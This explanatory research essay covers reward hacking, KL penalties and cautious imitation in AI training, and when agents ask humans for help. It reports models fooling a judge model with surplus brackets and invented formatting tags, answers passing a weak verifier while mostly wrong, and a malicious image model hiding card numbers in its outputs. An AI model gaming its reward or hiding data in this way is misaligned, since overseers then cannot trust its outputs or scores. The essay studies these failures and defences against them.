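In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each answer. If the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward has no heavy tails, but the verifier can still pass wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what a KL penalty does in that case, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

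Training maximises the pass rate minus β times the divergence K. If the agent starts at the base policy with pass rate p₀ and training never lowers this total, then

K ≤ (1 − p₀)/β

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the change in the probability of any set of answers, including the wrong ones that pass, to √(K/2). If the base policy passes 40% of the time and β is 10, the share of wrong but passing answers can rise by at most 17 percentage points. At a β of 0.3 or less, the limit is 100 points or more, so it doesn't restrict the change at all. Researchers often work in that range. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), for example, tests values from 0.001 to 0.3.

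Within that limit, the penalty favours answers that are likely under the base policy, whether right or wrong, because the developer calculates it from the two policies' probabilities alone. Moya and colleagues imagine two worlds with the same verifier, in which every accepted answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other. Training, including the penalty, is identical in both. Any update that makes wrong answers rarer in the first world makes right answers rarer in the second, so no penalty of this kind can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones.

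The penalty can even do harm. Suppose the base policy gives a correct answer 60% of the time and a wrong answer that also passes the verifier 40% of the time, and training has somehow raised the share of correct answers to 90%. The verifier scores both answers equally, so only the penalty still influences the agent's choice between them, and it pulls the agent back towards 60%.

Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompts included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but 2.2% were correct. The experiment tested the verifier and didn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty. When the training also used correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The labels showed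 which accepted answers were right, information that neither the verifier nor a penalty contains.

### Resetting the base policy

Some developers periodically replace the base policy with the current agent, so that the penalty starts again from zero. In theory this just weakens the penalty. After one round of training to the optimum, the agent's policy is proportional to q(a) exp(r(a)/β). The second round starts from there and multiplies by the same factor again:

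p₂(a) ∝ q(a) exp(2r(a)/β)

After k rounds, the agent has the policy it would have reached in a single round with β/k. In the disk repair with β = 4, the harmful action has a probability of 0.09% after one round, 0.84% after two, 41% after four and 99.98% after eight. The divergence the developer sees stays fairly small. After four rounds, the agent's policy is about 0.45 nats from the latest base policy, compared with 3.1 nats from the technicians' policy.

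Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues derive the same equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), but resets often improved the results in their experiments. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. The table gives the share of summaries that the larger model scored above a reference summary.

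| Model | Fixed base policy | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Weakening the penalty alone couldn't match the resets. For the smaller Pythia model, none of the values of β tried with a fixed base policy did as well. The theory compares only the final optimum, whereas real training stops before reaching it, and its result depends on the path it takes.

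Ackermann and colleagues think the route matters because of how steep the reward is. Just after a reset, the reward climbs quickly and small changes to the network have large effects. If training continues long after the reward has levelled off, the network settles in a flatter region, where the proxy agrees better with the true reward, and the next round starts from there. They prove a version of this link between flatness and agreement for smooth, continuous actions, but the proof doesn't cover language models. They also warn that a proxy could be both flat and wrong.

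The benefit was not consistent. In a second set of experiments, on following general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed base policy for one model size and worse for the other two. All these scores are also averages, and an average over summaries would barely change if an action were disastrous once in 10,000 cases. After several resets, the base policy is no longer a model of people, so any protection that came from human behaviour is weaker.

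### Who still uses a KL penalty

Whether developers train a language model with a KL penalty towards an imitative model now depends largely on where the reward comes from. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models were trained with one, but this is no longer true.

The penalty is still a typical part of training when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because an agent that maximises only the learned reward may exploit errors in it.

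Many developers have dropped the penalty for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the training methods DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero leave it out, while DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL keep it but reset the base policy periodically. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the large models trained without it, and Kimi K2 as one whose developers kept it to make training more stable. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. This evidence all comes from openly published methods and doesn't establish what the developers of the leading closed models do.

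DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero instead clip each update, limiting how much the agent's probabilities can change in one step. This keeps training steady, but it doesn't keep the agent close to human behaviour, because many small steps in the same direction can take it any distance away.

Developers drop the penalty mainly because it slows learning and limits how far a model can improve on its starting point. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* gives an extreme case with a model of half a billion parameters. On the MathIR tasks, the strongest penalty reduced the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses verified solutions instead. On another set of tasks, PantryPlan, the same penalty did slightly better than rehearsal and kept the answers more varied, partly because the starting model already solved those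 tasks in many ways.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the same penalty with both kinds of reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems, and either a fixed rule or another language model judged the answers. They also tried penalizing the steepness of the reward, without a base policy. The figures are the share of test problems the models actually solved.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Steepness penalty |
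|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judging model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judging model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule supplied the reward, the KL penalty only hindered training. When a judging model supplied it and there was no penalty, the larger agent ended up far worse than before training. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented most of that damage, but the steepness penalty did better in every comparison.

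Even when developers use a KL penalty, it may not affect the agent quite as they intended. They have to estimate the divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that the estimator in common versions of GRPO biases the direction in which training pushes the agent. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers corrected the estimator for their own training.

The disk repair is closer to a task scored by a judging model than to one scored by a rule. A program can count rows in a table, but nobody has a complete rule for a safe repair. An employer who copies the mathematics recipe and sets β to zero therefore removes the penalty in the kind of task where it has helped most.

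## Asking a human when the demonstrations give no guidance

No fixed set of demonstrations covers every situation. However many repairs the employer records, the agent will eventually face a combination of faults that none of them includes, and it will have to guess what the technicians would have done. Its own actions also lead to states the technicians never reached. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

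An agent that can ask a person for the next action doesn't have to guess. It can act alone where the demonstrations show what to do, ask where they don't, and learn from each answer. The difficulty is deciding when to ask. If the agent asks too rarely, it will eventually make an irreversible mistake, but if it asks about everything, it doesn't save the person any work.

### The cautious imitator

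Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for tasks that never restart. Their example is a sales representative, who can't reboot a relationship with a client after a mistake. At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It weighs a list of possible models of the human by how well each one predicted the human's past choices. Actions that the agent chose itself don't count.
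2. It ranks the models and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those above it.
3. It gives every action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
4. These probabilities add up to 1 or less. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to choose.

Suppose two models of the technician remain, and the possible actions are to take a snapshot, redirect the orders or restore last night's backup.

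| | Snapshot | Redirect | Restore backup | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Ordinary imitator, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.05 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

If model A is right, the technician's answers bring the totals to 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which is close to what she would do alone. Her answers also count against model B, which predicts fewer snapshots than she takes. If the two models start with equal weights and α is one in a million, the agent drops model B after about 130 answers, or 1,300 decisions, and stops asking. If model B is right, she will eventually restore the backup when asked, which immediately rules out model A.

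The guarantee depends on the true model being among those the agent keeps. The lowest probability that any kept model gives an action then can't exceed the true probability, so the agent never takes an action by itself that the human wouldn't take in that situation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. In the example, the chance that the agent ever drops the true model is at most two in a million.

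They also prove that requests become rarer. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are m possible actions, then

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ m α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

If the sum of cubes is finite, the agent can keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, if the probability of asking fell as 1/√t, the agent would make about 2,000 requests in its first million decisions and have a 0.1% chance of asking on the millionth. The bound is far too loose for planning, though. In the two-model example, the sum of cubes is about 1.3 and the bound is about 2 × 10²⁰.

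In a simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agency employee who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. It began with about half a million possible models of her taste, and a client left if the recommendations became clearly unlike hers. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or about 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

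The imitator's list included the simulated employee's true policy, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this will often be unrealistic for a real person. If every model on the list makes the same mistake, they agree and the agent doesn't ask. The developer also has to set α well below the true model's starting weight without knowing that weight. A smaller α is safer but makes the agent ask more questions.

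### A cautious base policy for the anchor

The previous section described a theorem by Cohen and colleagues showing that an agent can pursue its reward after something new happens while staying close, in KL divergence, to an ordinary imitator. A cautious imitator closes this loophole. Write ν for its probabilities, h for the human's and p for the agent's. Because ν(a) ≤ h(a) for every action, ln(p(a)/ν(a)) is at least ln(p(a)/h(a)), and therefore

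D(p ‖ ν) ≥ D(p ‖ h)

Any limit on the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator then also limits its divergence from the human. In the table, an agent that always restores the backup diverges from the ordinary imitator by only ln 20, or about 3 nats. Its divergence from the cautious imitator is infinite, as is its divergence from a technician who never restores the backup.

The models' predictions may differ so much that no policy is close to the cautious imitator. The agent must therefore be allowed not to act, and ideally it asks for help instead. Staying close to the cautious imitator would also prevent some superhuman solutions, because it excludes anything the human might never do. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" but not the best possible.

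### Attempts at a practical version

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable way to approximate the cautious imitator. They thought a group of separately trained models might be a step towards an approximation, but they were reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe was possible without a strong argument that the group covered every plausible account of the human. Five networks trained on the same recordings could easily all be wrong about the same situations.

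*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies nearly the same rule to existing generative models, some of which may be malicious. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average across all the models. After R rejections it gives no answer. Its risk of producing any kind of harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

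When s and R are both 1, this is the cautious imitator's rule for a fixed list of models, except that the algorithm abstains instead of asking a human. For models A and B, allowing a second attempt would cut abstentions from 10% to 1% but double the permitted risk.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in every picture. With s = 2, the algorithm returned none of those pictures for 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The test was easy because the malicious source gave its own pictures a probability of 1, which made them stand out. For long texts, the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap so little that the algorithm nearly always abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also requires that a group of models always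 keep some chance of eventually giving a usable answer, even a risky one.

Other methods give up the guarantee and let a learner ask when it expects to make a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a method by Hoque and colleagues (2021) that uses two thresholds. The learner starts asking when its estimated error is high and continues until the estimate is well below that level, so it asks more questions in total but interrupts the human less often. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a statistical method for putting error limits on predictions to control the learner's questions. Both methods assume that the task restarts.

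### Ask constantly or fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a list of weighted hypotheses about the world and judge the agent against the person it can ask, whom they call the mentor. Let μₜ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t when the agent takes action a in situation x. The agent's regret after T rounds is

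R = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

This is the mentor's chance of getting through every round minus the agent's chance of doing so. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Their first result is that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero over time, there are tasks in which its regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor never fails and the agent almost certainly does. For example, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range has 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. The wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will be wrong about 450,000 times,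 and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

No algorithm can avoid this, because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules of the form "stop if the temperature is above some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. This version also requires the situations to be spread out enough that no narrow range of them is overwhelmingly likely.

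The other condition is local generalisation. If the mentor's action in one situation is safe, the same action must be almost as safe in a similar situation, with a difference in risk of at most L times the distance between the two. Regret and the rate of asking then both fall to zero as the number of rounds grows, if the agent follows this rule:

1. Keep a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following. Now and then, ask the mentor at random and reduce the weight of the policies that predicted wrongly.
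2. Otherwise, draw a policy from the list and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is too far away, ask. If not, act.

The random questions keep mistakes infrequent, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

Local generalisation fails if the agent measures similarity badly. For the disk repair, the agent would need a measure that treats the moments just before and just after the snapshot finishes as very different.

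### When mistakes are permanent

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unlabelled actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent can't learn which is which without risking permanent low reward. Some definitions of regret compare the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent stuck with low reward then counts as doing well, because nothing it does afterwards matters. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same start.

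Their proof divides this regret into two parts. One compares the states the agent reaches with those the mentor would have reached, and the other compares the agent's and mentor's actions in the states the agent reaches. Their total is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, when that regret is measured as a sum instead of a product. If that regret shrinks to zero, so does the average loss of reward per step.

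The same kind of algorithm therefore works in both settings, but it may need to ask an enormous number of questions. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the rate of asking after T decisions falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, the bound after a million decisions is about 3% when n is 1. When n is 10, it is 53%, and it reaches 10% only after 10²² decisions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect way of recognising unfamiliar states, which nobody has.

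### An adviser who avoids traps

In these results the agent at best approaches the mentor's performance. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows how an agent can do better than the person it asks. A trap is a state that permanently destroys value, and Kosoy points out that many standard learning algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. Her agent can delegate any action to an adviser who meets two conditions in every state:

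- The adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- The adviser takes one of the best long-term actions with a probability greater than some ε above zero.

With ε at 0.05, the adviser could choose a poor but harmless action 95% of the time. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each step, it delegates if there is any remaining hypothesis under which the adviser would never take the planned action. When the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on the number of delegations rises tenfold and the bound on average regret falls tenfold.

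The first condition doesn't allow for accidents. Suppose that in one repair out of 1,000, a technician pulls the disk before the snapshot is ready. Kosoy's agent would treat that action as safe and could take it every time if doing so saved a minute. The cautious imitator would take it on its own no more often than she does.

### Late answers and wrong answers

All these methods assume that the human answers at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), these requests spiked, and the backlog caused delays that worsened congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. An ambulance was held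 up for 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars.

The theorems limit how often one agent asks, but a whole fleet can meet the same new situation at once. If 1,000 cars each need help once a week at random times, their operators get about six requests an hour. If a power cut makes every car ask within the same hour, the operators get 1,000. Waiting for an answer can also do harm, for example when a stopped car blocks an ambulance. An agent repairing a server should therefore ask before it pulls the disk, while waiting is still safe.

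The human mentor may also be wrong. Regret measures only how much worse the agent does than the mentor, so an agent with zero regret is as dangerous as its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

An imitation gap causes a less obvious failure. In the earlier example with two standby machines, every plausible model based on the agent's inputs eventually gives each machine a probability of one half. The cautious imitator asks only when it is uncertain about the technician's policy. Since the models agree, it picks a machine at random without asking. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the technician's choices depend only on what the agent can also observe.

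Asking a human for the next action doesn't help much when the best action is beyond human skill. No technician would change settings on 200 machines within a tenth of a second, so the cautious imitator would never do it and Kosoy's second condition would fail. The agent could instead propose the change and ask for approval, but then the technician would have to judge a change she couldn't make herself. Kalai and colleagues cite results showing that some vulnerabilities planted in software can't be found by a person or an AI inspecting the code.

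### Tests of agents that can ask

Most working agents have no such rule and use their own judgment about when to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested that judgment on 300 database and software tasks. They removed or obscured three to five essential details in each task and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human. The tool supplied a detail only if the agent asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

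| Model | Database, all details given | Database, must ask | Software, all details given | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The tasks were demanding because an agent had to obtain every missing detail to pass. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details, but only 11% when it had to ask without first exploring the database. Many of these details become visible only once work has begun. *JarvisBench* (2026) therefore selects tasks in which a decision that belongs to the user emerges only after the agent has made some progress. Trinh and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can improve an agent's judgment. When they rewarded a 32-billion-parameter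 model for relevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios involving actions such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. The models chose to go ahead less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. But when the models had to carry out 48 of the tasks with tools, every one of them stopped to ask less often than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tests a model only by having it judge proposed actions will therefore overestimate how often it stops to ask.

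People don't fully agree on when an agent should ask. Pochampally's three annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models tested with it decided correctly at least 97% of the time. An employer should therefore list the commands that always need a technician's approval, instead of telling the agent to ask when it is unsure. The list covers only risks that somebody foresaw, so the agent still needs a way to recognise new situations.
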